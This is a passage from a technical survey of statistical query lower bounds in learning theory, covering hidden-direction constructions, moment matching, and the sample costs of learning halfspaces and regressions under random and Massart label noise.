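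A small change to the game covers such classes. The candidates' correlations with one another may be far from zero as long as they are all nearly equal. The oracle now returns a value near the middle of the candidates' correlations with h instead of 0. Each answer again eliminates few candidates, so with d candidates an algorithm needs at least dτ²/3 queries to reach high accuracy.

### From functions to distributions

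So far, the input distribution has been known and only the labeling function has been unknown. Noisy labels require a more general framework, because the same input can have either label and the flip rate may be unknown. Feldman and colleagues developed one that replaces candidate functions with candidate distributions over whole data points. An SQ algorithm then has to determine which candidate the data come from. In a less demanding version, it only has to determine whether they come from one of the candidates or from a fixed reference distribution D.

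The oracle now answers each query q with its average under D. This is a valid answer for a candidate D_i unless the averages of q under D_i and under D differ by more than the tolerance. To measure the difference, let

r_i(z) = D_i(z)/D(z) − 1,

where z is a data point and D(z) its probability or density. The function r_i records how much more or less likely each point is under the candidate than under the reference. The difference between the two averages equals E_D[q(z)r_i(z)], the correlation between q and r_i under D. So r_i plays the part that f_i played before.

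The pairwise correlation of two candidates is the absolute value of E_D[r_i(z)r_j(z)]. For ordinary learning, D can be the distribution that labels each input by a fair coin flip. If a function f determines the true labels, then r(x, y) = y·f(x), and the pairwise correlation of two candidates is the absolute value of the correlation of their functions. Random classification noise at rate η multiplies r by 1 − 2η, so it multiplies every pairwise correlation by (1 − 2η)².

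Learning is at least as hard as detecting whether the labels are coin flips. An algorithm that can find a hypothesis noticeably better than guessing needs one more query to detect this, for the correlation between that hypothesis and the labels. The true correlation is 0 if the labels are coin flips and noticeably above 0 otherwise. A lower bound for detection is therefore also a lower bound for learning, apart from that one query.

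### Trading queries for sample size

The SQ dimension requires every pair of candidates to have low correlation, which can be too strict. In the hidden clique problem, for instance, most pairs of possible cliques barely overlap, but a few overlap almost completely. Feldman and colleagues therefore use the average correlation over all pairs in a set of candidates, including each candidate paired with itself.

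For a threshold γ, the statistical dimension is the largest d such that every set containing at least 1/d of the candidates has average correlation at most γ. A high statistical dimension means that even sets containing a small fraction of the candidates have low average correlation.

The lower bound follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. If a query of tolerance τ eliminates a set of candidates, the average correlation of that set exceeds τ². When τ = √γ, such a set contains, by definition, less than a fraction 1/d of the candidates, so the algorithm needs at least d queries. Feldman and colleagues prove the same bound for VSTAT(1/(3γ)), the oracle whose accuracy matches an average over 1/(3γ) examples. An algorithm that solves the detection problem with probability 2/3 still needs at least d/3 queries.

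Varying γ shows how the number of queries needed falls as the sample size grows. Parities on 30 bits are uncorrelated, so in a set of s candidates only each candidate's pairing with itself contributes to the average correlation, which is 1/s. The statistical dimension is then 2^30 × γ. An algorithm that always succeeds needs about 36,000 queries to VSTAT(10,000) but only about 360 to VSTAT(1,000,000). The number of queries times the VSTAT parameter is always at least 2^30/3, or about 360 million.

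If the candidates are somewhat correlated, a limit on their pairwise correlations gives a useful bound only up to a certain sample size. For example, with 10^12 candidates whose pairwise correlations are at most 10^−6, and each of which has correlation 1 with itself, the theorem requires about a million queries to VSTAT(167,000). Once the sample size reaches about 333,000, the largest allowed average correlation is no higher than the pairwise limit of 10^−6, so that limit no longer gives a useful bound, however many candidates there are. The theorem therefore shows that an SQ algorithm must either make a very large number of queries or get more accurate answers than a sample of a certain size would provide. The number of candidates mainly determines the number of queries, and their correlations determine the sample size.

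### What "unconditional" means

Papers often call these lower bounds unconditional because the proofs assume nothing unproved about computation. The bounds count only queries, so the algorithm may run for any length of time between them and may use query functions that no computer could evaluate in practice. The bounds would therefore hold even if P = NP, whereas evidence based on the security of a cipher would no longer hold if someone broke the cipher.

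For weak learning under a known input distribution, the main obstacle is getting useful answers to queries rather than processing them, so counting queries and ignoring computation loses surprisingly little. Blum and colleagues show that if polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance suffice when computation is unlimited, then polynomial-time algorithms also exist, although each input length may need its own algorithm with a suitable list of functions built in.

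Nobody can currently prove a comparable result for all algorithms that see examples. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find the best-fitting member of any class whose functions have short descriptions and are easy to evaluate. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such a class would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

SQ lower bounds avoid this obstacle because they apply only to SQ algorithms. On clean examples, Gaussian elimination finds a parity on 100 bits in roughly a million steps, while every SQ algorithm with tolerance 0.01 needs more than 10^25 queries.

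## How does a signal hidden in one direction make learning hard?

Parity functions give the elimination proof exponentially many uncorrelated candidates, but their inputs are bits. Halfspaces and most statistical problems involve real numbers, so their lower bounds need different candidates. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) built them from directions in high-dimensional space. Most modern SQ lower bounds, including many for noisy labels, use this construction.

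### Gaussian in every direction but one

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It looks the same from every side: the projection of the data onto any direction v (a vector of length 1) is a standard one-dimensional Gaussian, G. Now pick a secret direction v and replace G along v with some other distribution A, leaving the data Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The result, P_v, has density

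P_v(x) = A(v·x) × (Gaussian density of the part of x perpendicular to v).

The hidden-direction problem is to decide whether data come from the standard Gaussian or from P_v for some unknown direction v. The algorithm knows A, so v is the only unknown part of P_v. This problem is known as non-Gaussian component analysis, a name from signal processing.

Exhaustive search solves the problem with little data. The search lays a fine grid over all directions, projects the sample onto each, and checks whether the projection looks like A or like G. The grid has exponentially many directions, but the logarithm of their number is only proportional to d. By the same reasoning as for N hypotheses, about d examples are enough under mild conditions on A. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure. An SQ algorithm can also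 run this search, with one fairly coarse query per direction. The lower bound concerns algorithms that do not make exponentially many queries.

### Why the moments must match

The jth moment of a distribution is the average of x^j. For G, the first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15.

Some choices of A make v easy to find. If A has mean 0.5, the average data point is v/2, which an algorithm can find with d queries. If A has mean 0 but a variance different from G's, the algorithm can find v from the averages of all products of two coordinates, which takes about d²/2 queries. In general, if A first differs from G at the jth moment, the algorithm can find v from the averages of all products of j coordinates, of which there are roughly d^j. The problem is therefore hard only if A matches G's first k moments for a reasonably large k.

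Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that this is nearly all it takes. Their proof uses the Hermite polynomials, which in normalized form begin

h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6, h₄(t) = (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24.

Under G, each has mean 0 and mean square 1, and any two are uncorrelated. The function r from the previous section, which records how much more likely each point is under a candidate than under the reference, can be written as a sum of them:

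A(t)/G(t) − 1 = a₁h₁(t) + a₂h₂(t) + a₃h₃(t) + …,

where a_i is the average of h_i under A. Since h_i contains no power above t^i, matching k moments makes a₁ to a_k all zero.

Now take two candidate directions, v and v'. Under the standard Gaussian, the correlation between h_i(v·x) and h_i(v'·x) is (v·v')^i, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. The pairwise correlation of P_v and P_v' is therefore

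a_{k+1}² (v·v')^{k+1} + a_{k+2}² (v·v')^{k+2} + …,

which is at most |v·v'|^{k+1} × χ²(A, G). The last factor is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of all the a_i², which measures how far A is from G overall. The original theorem requires it to be finite.

### From perpendicular directions to a lower bound

In high dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two random ones is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. The chance that it exceeds 0.1 in size is then below 4 × 10^−22, so ten billion random directions will, with about 98% probability, all have inner products below 0.1 with one another. In general, for any c between 0 and 1/2, there are 2^Ω(d^c) directions whose inner products are all at most about d^(c − 1/2). (Here Ω(d^c) means at least a constant multiple of d^c.)

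If c is small, the candidates' correlations are therefore at most about d^(−(k+1)/2). By the statistical dimension argument, an SQ algorithm must then either make exponentially many queries, 2^Ω(d^(c/2)), or get answers as accurate as an average over roughly d^((k+1)/2) examples. For d = 10,000, leaving out constants, the chi-squared factor and the slack c:

| Moments matched | Correlation at inner product 0.01 | Examples needed without exponentially many queries |
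|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−4 | d = 10^4 |
| 2 | 10^−6 | d^1.5 = 10^6 |
| 3 | 10^−8 | d² = 10^8 |
| 5 | 10^−12 | d³ = 10^12 |
| 9 | 10^−20 | d⁵ = 10^20 |

The first row has no gap because learning requires about d examples anyway. The gap appears with the second matched moment and widens with each additional one.

For any fixed k, the bound is still polynomial in d. To rule out every polynomial-time SQ algorithm, researchers choose distributions A for which k grows with d. However, k can't grow as large as d, because Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the usual bound would then exceed the 2^O(d) time that exhaustive search takes.

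### An example with two clusters

Let A be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means a and −a, each with variance 1 − a². By symmetry, its first and third moments are 0. Its variance is a² + (1 − a²) = 1, so three moments match. The fourth is

a⁴ + 6a²(1 − a²) + 3(1 − a²)² = 3 − 2a⁴,

instead of 3. With a = 0.9, the two means are more than four standard deviations apart, and the fourth moment is 1.69. In d dimensions the data form two flat clouds, one above the other, which the literature calls parallel pancakes. Anyone who knew v could assign 98% of the points to the right cloud, but the means and covariances of the data are exactly those of a single round Gaussian.

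Any algorithm needs a minimum number of examples, however long it runs. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a lemma for the case where A has mean 0. With fewer than about d/(8χ²) examples, any method's probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed signal add up to at least 0.2. For a = 0.9, the chi-squared divergence χ² is about 0.35, so at d = 10,000 this limit is roughly 3,600 examples.

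*Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance* (Davis, Díaz and Wang, 2021) studies how to recover the two clusters. When they are well separated, searching through every way of splitting the sample in two achieves the best possible error with about d examples, while the paper's efficient method uses about d², both up to logarithmic factors. For each example x, the efficient method forms the d × d matrix of products of x's coordinates and multiplies it by ‖x‖² − d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It then averages these matrices over the sample. The expected value of the average is 2 in any direction perpendicular to v and 2 − 2a⁴ along v, or 0.69 when a = 0.9, so v is the direction in which the expected matrix is smallest. But with n examples the sampling error of the matrix is about d/√n, which hides the difference until n exceeds about d².

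Davis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The number of examples needed grew in proportion to d for an integer-programming solver, which they could run only up to 29 dimensions, and to d² for three efficient methods, which they ran up to 115 dimensions.

The SQ lower bound for three matched moments also grows as d², but the constants matter at realistic sizes. We can calculate the statistical dimension by taking all directions as candidates and averaging the correlations over the closest millionth of them. For a = 0.9 and d = 10,000, this shows that an algorithm limited to about a million queries needs VSTAT(690,000), the accuracy of an average over 690,000 examples. This number is about d²/145. Allowing a trillion queries lowers it only to about 165,000. With ten times as many dimensions, both numbers would be 100 times larger, while exhaustive search would need only about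 ten times as much data.

### Matching more moments

The example belongs to a larger family. The points −1 and 1, with probability 1/2 each, match the first three moments of G. The points 0, √3 and −√3, with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, match the first five. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method for computing integrals, gives s points and probabilities that match the first 2s − 1 moments for any s. Scaling the points slightly towards 0 and replacing each with a narrow Gaussian preserves the match and produces s parallel pancakes.

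By the reasoning behind the table, an SQ algorithm needs about d^s examples or exponentially many queries to find s Gaussians hidden along one direction in d dimensions. In principle, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in d and s. Diakonikolas and colleagues concluded that no SQ algorithm can learn mixtures of s arbitrary Gaussians in time polynomial in both d and s.

These hard mixtures have very uneven weights. With ten points, the outermost two each have probability of about 4 in a million. *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) notes that the lower bounds do not apply to some mixtures, citing work on components that share a covariance and have weights of at least 1 over a polynomial in s.

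Other problems need a different A, because P_v must also be a valid instance of the problem. For regression with corrupted data, one can mix a Gaussian with a second distribution chosen to restore the first three moments. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), SQ algorithms then need on the order of d² examples to get beyond a certain accuracy. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) cuts a small tail off the Gaussian and repairs the moments by slightly changing the density near the center. The high-dimensional part of the proof stays the same each time, so the researcher only has to solve a one-dimensional problem.

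### Distributions concentrated on points

The chi-squared condition excludes some natural choices of A. In the two-cluster example, the divergence rises to about 57 when each cluster has standard deviation 0.01, and it becomes infinite at a = 1, where the clusters shrink to single points. The original bound weakens as the divergence grows and eventually stops giving a useful lower bound, although three moments still match.

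Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, removed the condition. Pairwise correlations may then be infinite, so the proof cannot rely on them and instead analyzes the oracle's answers directly. Fix any query q with values between −1 and 1, and choose the direction v at random. For all but an exponentially small fraction of directions, the average of q under P_v is within about d^(−k/4) of its average under the standard Gaussian. An oracle can therefore answer every query with the Gaussian average, and its answers will almost certainly all be valid unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries or uses a finer tolerance.

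The argument requires bounded queries because the proof first cuts off the far tails of A, where high moments could be very large. This removes very little probability, so it barely changes the average of a bounded function. The moments need not match exactly, since a small mismatch ν adds only about ν to the tolerance at which the bound applies. The exponent k/4 is nearly the best possible, because for one choice of A a single query of tolerance d^(−(k+2)/4) solves the problem.

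The stronger theorem covers cases that the old one could not. It shows, for example, that no efficient SQ algorithm can distinguish a standard Gaussian from data in which a fixed fraction of the points lie exactly on a hidden hyperplane. Lattice basis reduction, which is not an SQ algorithm, solves some problems with a discrete A in polynomial time from only about d examples.

### Hiding the label

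Diakonikolas and Kane turned the unlabeled hidden-direction problem into a classification problem by using two distributions, A and B, along the same secret direction v. With probability p, the label is positive and the input comes from P_v built with A; otherwise, the label is negative and P_v is built with B. A learner that always predicts the more common label has error min(p, 1 − p). No efficient SQ algorithm does noticeably better if A and B both match many Gaussian moments.

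A and B can match many moments and still not overlap. Suppose the positive examples fall only within 0.1 of a whole number along v, with five times the Gaussian density there, and the negative examples do the same around the half-integers (±0.5, ±1.5 and so on). Someone who knew v could label every input correctly. Yet A and B both have mean 0, their variances differ by less than a millionth, and both fourth moments are within 0.00001 of 3. Averages of low powers of the data therefore give almost no information about the label, even along v. The moments match even more closely when the bands are narrower and closer together.

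The proof compares these data with a reference distribution in which x is a standard Gaussian and the label is positive with probability p whatever x is. For two directions v and v', the pairwise correlation of the labeled distributions is

p × (correlation of the two A versions) + (1 − p) × (correlation of the two B versions).

Moment matching makes both terms small, so detecting the signal is hard. Learning is at least as hard as detection, as with coin-flip labels, because here no hypothesis can have error below min(p, 1 − p) on the reference distribution.

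For exact statements, let ν be the largest mismatch in the first k moments and let

T = ν² + 2^(−k) × [χ²(A, G) + χ²(B, G)].

To reach error below min(p, 1 − p) − 4√T, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance finer than 2√T or at least 2^Ω(d) × T/[χ²(A, G) + χ²(B, G)] queries. Suppose p = 1/2, 40 moments match exactly and both divergences are 4, as they are for the bands above. Then T is about 7 × 10^−12, and an algorithm with tolerances no finer than about 0.000005 needs a number of queries exponential in d to get its error below 49.998%.

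The factor 2^(−k) replaces the earlier power of d because this version uses directions whose inner products only need to be below a small constant. There are 2^Ω(d) such directions, far more than in the original argument, but their correlations are larger. This version suits problems in which k grows with d.

Labels can also be real numbers. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) uses a version of the problem with a separate distribution A_y for each label value y. This version is hard for SQ algorithms when every A_y matches the Gaussian's first k moments.

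No label in the banded example is wrong, since a rule that follows the bands predicts them all. But a halfspace cannot follow alternating bands with a single threshold along v. In fact, any halfspace gives nearly the same average prediction on two distributions that both match enough Gaussian moments, so it cannot separate A from B. To get a lower bound for halfspaces with Massart noise, Diakonikolas and Kane therefore had to add products of the old coordinates as new coordinates and design the bands so that the remaining errors stay within the cap on the flip rate.

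## What does efficiency cost when all labels are flipped at the same rate?

Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces under random classification noise with error as close as desired to the optimum η, but they need a larger sample than an exhaustive search would.

By Kearns's noise theorem, an efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm for learning halfspaces from clean labels would be enough to learn them efficiently from noisy labels, but it was not obvious how to build such an algorithm. Linear programming fails when labels are noisy. The Perceptron, from the 1950s, is easier to adapt. Whenever its current halfspace misclassifies an example, it shifts the weights w to fit that example better. *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (Bylander, 1994) made it tolerate noise by averaging many misclassified examples for each shift and adding a correction.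 But the running time still grew with 1/γ, where the margin γ is the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest input and can be extremely small.

*A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions* (Blum, Frieze and colleagues, 1996) removed this dependence. The algorithm first discards a small fraction of the inputs as outliers, because they lie much farther from some hyperplane through the origin than the average input does. A modified Perceptron then finds a halfspace that predicts noticeably better than guessing on the remaining inputs, and the algorithm combines several such halfspaces into an accurate classifier. This showed that polynomial time is enough for every input distribution, but left open how many examples an efficient algorithm needs.

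### Sample sizes for halfspaces with a margin

The margin case gives the clearest comparison because the Perceptron is both efficient and optimal there on clean labels. If the inputs have length 1, the Perceptron needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples. Random flips barely change the number of examples that suffice in principle, as long as η stays well below 1/2. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues tried to find an efficient algorithm that matches this number under noise. After several failed attempts, they instead proved a lower bound and gave an algorithm that needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples.

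The lower bound takes η = 1/3. To reach error η + ε, an SQ algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in a power of 1/γ or get answers as accurate as an average over roughly 1/(√γ ε²) examples. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enough in principle | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |
| SQ lower bound | 1/(√γ ε²) | 32,000 |
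| Efficient algorithms since 2023 | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| Best efficient algorithm before 2023 | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | 100,000,000 |

The lower bound depends on ε in the same way as the number of examples the algorithm uses, but it depends much more weakly on γ. It exceeds the number of examples needed in principle only when ε is below about γ^1.5, or 0.03 in this example.

Other researchers have matched the algorithm's rate with different methods, and nobody has improved on it. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, and Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently obtained 1/(γ²ε²) for error η + ε, even when the flip rate varies but stays below η. When every label is flipped at rate η, that error is within ε of the optimum.

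### Where the extra factor of 1/ε comes from

The 2023 algorithm starts from any w and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the sample average of

g(w) = ½ [(1 − 2η) sign(w·x) − y] x.

Suppose w is already the target. Each correctly labeled example then contributes −η sign(w·x)x, and each flipped one contributes (1 − η) sign(w·x)x. Since a fraction η of the labels are flipped, the contributions cancel on average and w stays where it is. In a sample of N examples they cancel only approximately, leaving a remainder with a typical length of √(η(1 − η)/N), or 0.3/√N when η = 0.1.

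The algorithm has to detect its remaining mistakes against this leftover. If w disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of the inputs, all close to the boundary, the disagreement may change the average of g by only about (1 − 2η)γε along the line from the target to w. For η = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this change is 0.0008. The leftover is about 0.003 with 10,000 examples, which is large enough to hide the change, and about 0.0003 with a million. Making the leftover smaller than γε takes on the order of η/(γ²ε²) examples, which is where the square comes from.

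The sample size in Diakonikolas and colleagues' analysis is about η/(γ²ε²) + 1/(γ²ε), where η is the flip rate. The first term is zero when the labels are clean, and it no longer dominates once η is no larger than about ε. At ε = 0.01, a flip rate of 1% therefore increases the sample size by only a constant factor.

Exhaustive search avoids the problem by comparing hypotheses directly. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.1, a halfspace that disagrees with the target on 1% of inputs will differ from it on about 100 examples, where the wrong halfspace makes about 80 more mistakes, give or take 10. Flips among the other 9,900 examples add equally to both counts, so they don't affect the comparison. But the right halfspace must be among the candidates, and there are far too many to try.

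Analyzing one algorithm cannot show that all SQ algorithms have this limitation, so Diakonikolas and colleagues used a family of halfspaces that are hard to tell apart. The inputs are random strings of d values, each +1 or −1, where d is about 1/γ. The hidden halfspace has weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold so high that only a fraction 2ε of the inputs are positive. At ε = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 has about 200 positive inputs. Noise at rate 1/3 leaves about 133 of them labeled positive and adds about 3,270 false positives, so only about 4% of the positive labels are correct.

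Two hidden halfspaces with nearly perpendicular weight vectors have almost independent positive regions, and the covariance between these regions is at most about ε²/√d, up to logarithmic factors. With clean labels, the pairwise correlation used in SQ lower bounds is this covariance divided by the frequency of positive labels, roughly 2ε. This division makes the correlation much larger, so the resulting bound grows only as 1/ε. With a third of the labels flipped, positive labels are common, and the correlation stays near ε²/√d. At ε = 0.01, the flips make the correlation about 100 times smaller. An SQ algorithm without exponentially many queries therefore needs answers as accurate as estimates from about √d/ε² examples, which is 1/(√γ ε²) because d is about 1/γ.

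### Gaussian inputs and rare classes

One might suspect that the difficulty comes from allowing such artificial inputs. But Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, found a similar gap when the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions. In principle, d/ε examples suffice. Their efficient algorithm uses about

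d/ε + d/max(p, ε)²

examples, where p is the share of inputs in the rarer class. The SQ lower bound is about √d/p² for a target error of η + p/3, so it becomes √d/ε² when p is close to ε. With d = 100 and p and ε both about 0.01, the sample sizes are 10,000 in principle, 100,000 for the lower bound and a million for the algorithm.

The number of examples the algorithm needs depends heavily on p, the probability of the rarer class. When p is at least √ε, or 10% for ε = 0.01, it needs only about d/ε examples, as it would without label noise. This includes any halfspace through the origin, which splits Gaussian inputs evenly. When p is well below ε, the learner can predict the common class every time. The quadratic increase is therefore worst when the rare class is just too large to ignore.

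The algorithm works in two stages, and only the first needs a large sample. The first stage averages yx over N examples to get a rough estimate of the hidden direction. The average's component along that direction is roughly proportional to p, and its perpendicular component is sampling error of about √(d/N). The first component exceeds the second only when N is above about d/p². The second stage improves the estimate using only inputs in a thin band around the current boundary, where a constant fraction of the current predictions are wrong. This takes about d/ε examples.

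The Gaussian result also suggests a stronger lower bound for the margin problem. After rescaling to length 1, a typical Gaussian input lies about 1/√d from a hyperplane through the origin, so a margin of γ corresponds roughly to d = 1/γ². Substituting this into √d/ε² gives 1/(γε²), or 100,000 examples for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. In 2023 the researchers wrote that they believed they could prove this bound by adapting their construction. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite it as proved, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues, writing in the same month, still cite the weaker bound with √γ. In this example, the best algorithm uses ten times as many examples as even the stronger bound requires.

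For Gaussian inputs, the remaining gap is a factor of √d. A better analysis of the same detection problem cannot close it, because an algorithm can detect the signal with about √d/p² examples. A stronger lower bound would have to use the fact that a learner must find the hidden direction, not just detect that one exists.

*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* attributes the difficulty of the first stage to all labels being flipped at the same rate. It studies a simple estimator that averages the inputs of only the examples with the rarer label. With clean labels, the rare class lies far from the origin in one direction, so this average points almost exactly the right way after about d/p examples. Uniform flips ruin the estimator because most examples with the rare label are then mislabeled inputs from the bulk of the data, which carry very little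 information about the direction.

The estimator keeps the d/p rate if the flip probability falls with distance from the boundary. This holds even if labels at the boundary are almost random and false examples of the rare class outnumber real ones. Most of these false examples lie near the boundary, which is itself far from the origin in the right direction, so averaging them in still helps. The flip probability can fall very slowly, but it must not level off over long distances. Crowdsourced labels can follow this pattern when annotators agree on clear cases and guess on ambiguous ones.

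A learner can therefore get around the lower bound if it has a second source of data. It can use about d/p examples with fading noise to find the rough direction, then about d/ε + 1/ε² examples with uniform noise to refine it. With d = 100 and p = ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 30,000 examples instead of a million. The lower bound does not apply because it assumes that the learner has only uniformly noisy labels. The method requires the same halfspace to be optimal for both sources.

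### Regression with few clean labels

A similar gap appears in linear regression, where the label is a real number. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, consider labels of the form

y = β·x + z,

where x is Gaussian, β is the unknown vector of coefficients, and the error z is exactly 0 with probability α. An adversary chooses how z is distributed, but z cannot depend on x. Because of this restriction, a learner can recover β even when nearly all labels are wrong.

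In principle, about d/α examples suffice. The true β exactly fits all of the roughly αN clean examples. Any other vector has only d coefficients to adjust, so with probability 1 it fits at most d examples exactly. With d = 100 and α = 0.01, a sample of 20,000 contains about 200 clean labels, so the true β fits about twice as many examples as any other vector can. But searching for the vector with the most exact fits is infeasible, and the known efficient algorithms need about d/α² examples, or a million here.

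The SQ lower bound is about √d/α², or 100,000. The proof draws z from an evenly spaced grid, with probabilities that follow a bell curve. If the spacing is proportional to α, then z is 0 with probability about α, as required. The low moments of z nearly match those of an ordinary Gaussian, so an SQ algorithm needs a superpolynomial number of queries or very accurate answers to tell the two kinds of error apart. With ordinary Gaussian errors, no label is exactly right. If β has length about α, any algorithm then needs about √d/α² examples even to detect that y depends on x.

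This gap exists only when the clean labels are exact. If they also carry a little Gaussian noise, even exhaustive search needs about d/α² examples, so the efficient algorithms are already optimal. For exact labels, it is still unknown where between √d/α² and d/α² the number of examples needed for efficient learning lies. An efficient algorithm can solve the instances used in the lower-bound proof with about √d/α² examples, so proving a higher bound would require harder instances. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that efficient learning needs d/α² examples, which would make the existing algorithms optimal here too.

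### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, efficient SQ algorithms can be less accurate, in addition to needing more data. A linear classifier for k classes has k weight vectors and predicts the class whose vector has the largest inner product with x. Random classification noise changes the label from the true class i to j with probability H_ij, which may differ between classes but not between inputs of the same class. The learner knows the matrix H. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* proves that, for some noise matrices with three classes, reaching error OPT + ε is superpolynomially hard for SQ algorithms.

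The paper illustrates the problem with this matrix:

| True class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The correct label is the most likely one in every row, so the true classifier is still optimal. But the third row is the average of the first two, so an equal mixture of classes 1 and 2 produces the same label frequencies as class 3.

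The hard instances use a hidden direction v. Far from the center along v, every input belongs to class 3. Near the center, the inputs fall into narrow bands that alternate between classes 1 and 2. A learner who cannot find v sees the central region as an even mixture of the two classes, with the same labels as class 3. The bands match many Gaussian moments, which is what makes v hard to find. (As with two classes, the proof adds products of the coordinates so that linear classifiers can follow the bands.)

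Always predicting class 3 gives an error of 0.6. If the central region holds 10% of the inputs, the true classifier has error 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58. In principle, about dk/(σε) examples contain enough information to close this gap, where σ is the smallest difference in any row between the probability of the correct label and that of a wrong one. Here σ = 0.1, so with d = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is around 300,000 examples.

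At first sight, this contradicts Kearns's noise theorem. An efficient SQ algorithm does exist for clean labels with any number of classes, so one might expect it to carry over to noisy ones. But Kearns proved the theorem for two labels, and the key step in his proof can fail for three. To recover the clean average of a query q, the learner needs a corrected query q′ whose average over the noisy labels of each true class equals q:

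H_i1 q′(x, 1) + H_i2 q′(x, 2) + H_i3 q′(x, 3) = q(x, i), for i = 1, 2 and 3.

With two labels and flip rate η, solving the corresponding equations means dividing by 1 − 2η, which is not zero when η is below 1/2. With the matrix above, the left side for class 3 is always the average of the left sides for classes 1 and 2, so a solution exists only if q(x, 3) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, 2). Even a simple query for the share of inputs in class 3 doesn't meet this condition, because its values for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1.

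Many noise matrices don't cause this problem. If 40% of labels change, split evenly between the other two classes, the equations always have a solution, and the correction magnifies sampling errors by a factor of only about 2.5. Existing methods for multiclass noise invert H in this way, and they become less efficient as H gets closer to having no inverse. The hardness result therefore depends on which classes the noise confuses as well as how often it changes a label.

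With more classes, the loss can be much larger. For any constant C, there are matrices with a number of classes proportional to C for which efficient SQ algorithms cannot guarantee an error of C × OPT. If σ is allowed to shrink as the dimension grows, these algorithms may be unable to do noticeably better than random guessing. With 100 classes, noise of around 1% can keep their error near 99%, although the best classifier's error is on the order of 1%.

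## What does it cost when the flip rate varies between examples?

Under Massart noise, the flip rate η(x) depends on the input and can take any value up to a cap η. Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces from such labels with error η + ε. No efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can guarantee noticeably lower error, even when almost every label is correct and the best halfspace has error close to zero. Efficient learners therefore end up with a less accurate classifier however much data they have, whereas with a uniform flip rate they only needed more data.

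### Why Kearns's correction fails

Kearns's correction splits a query into a part a(x) that ignores the label and a part b(x)y that depends on it. At an input x, the noisy label ỹ now averages (1 − 2η(x))y, so

E[b(x)ỹ] = E[(1 − 2η(x)) b(x)y].

A constant flip rate multiplies the average by a single factor, which the learner can divide out. When the flip rate varies between inputs, the factor varies too and the learner does not know it, so no single division can undo the noise.

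Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, worked out what the noisy average measures instead. Multiply the probability of each input by 1 − 2η(x), then rescale so that the total is 1. This gives a new input distribution D′, and the noisy average equals

Z × (the clean average of b(x)y under D′), where Z = E[1 − 2η(x)].

In the earlier example, 5% of inputs have flip rate 0.4 and the rest are reliable. The unreliable inputs get a weight of 0.2, so their share falls from 5% to about 1%, and Z = 0.96.

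The average of a(x) does not involve labels, so it is still taken over the original distribution. An SQ algorithm that adds the two parts mixes measurements of two different distributions, and the sum may be wrong for both.

Algorithms that use only correlational queries avoid this problem, because all their answers come from D′. If such an algorithm works for every input distribution, it works for D′ too. The learner only has to guess Z, by trying a grid of values. A mistake at x adds only 1 − 2η(x) to the noisy error under the original distribution, so a hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs under D′ has noisy error OPT + Zε under the original distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore get near-optimal error under Massart noise for every class that correlational queries can learn under all input distributions. Feldman's result, mentioned earlier, shows that halfspaces are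 not such a class.

The problem gets harder when an adversary flips fewer labels than a uniform rate η would, because methods for uniform noise rely on the rate being uniform. Chen and colleagues also saw this in experiments on the UCI Adult dataset. When they added noise outside one demographic group, standard algorithms sometimes became much less accurate on that group, even though its own labels were no noisier than before.

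### The algorithm that reaches η + ε

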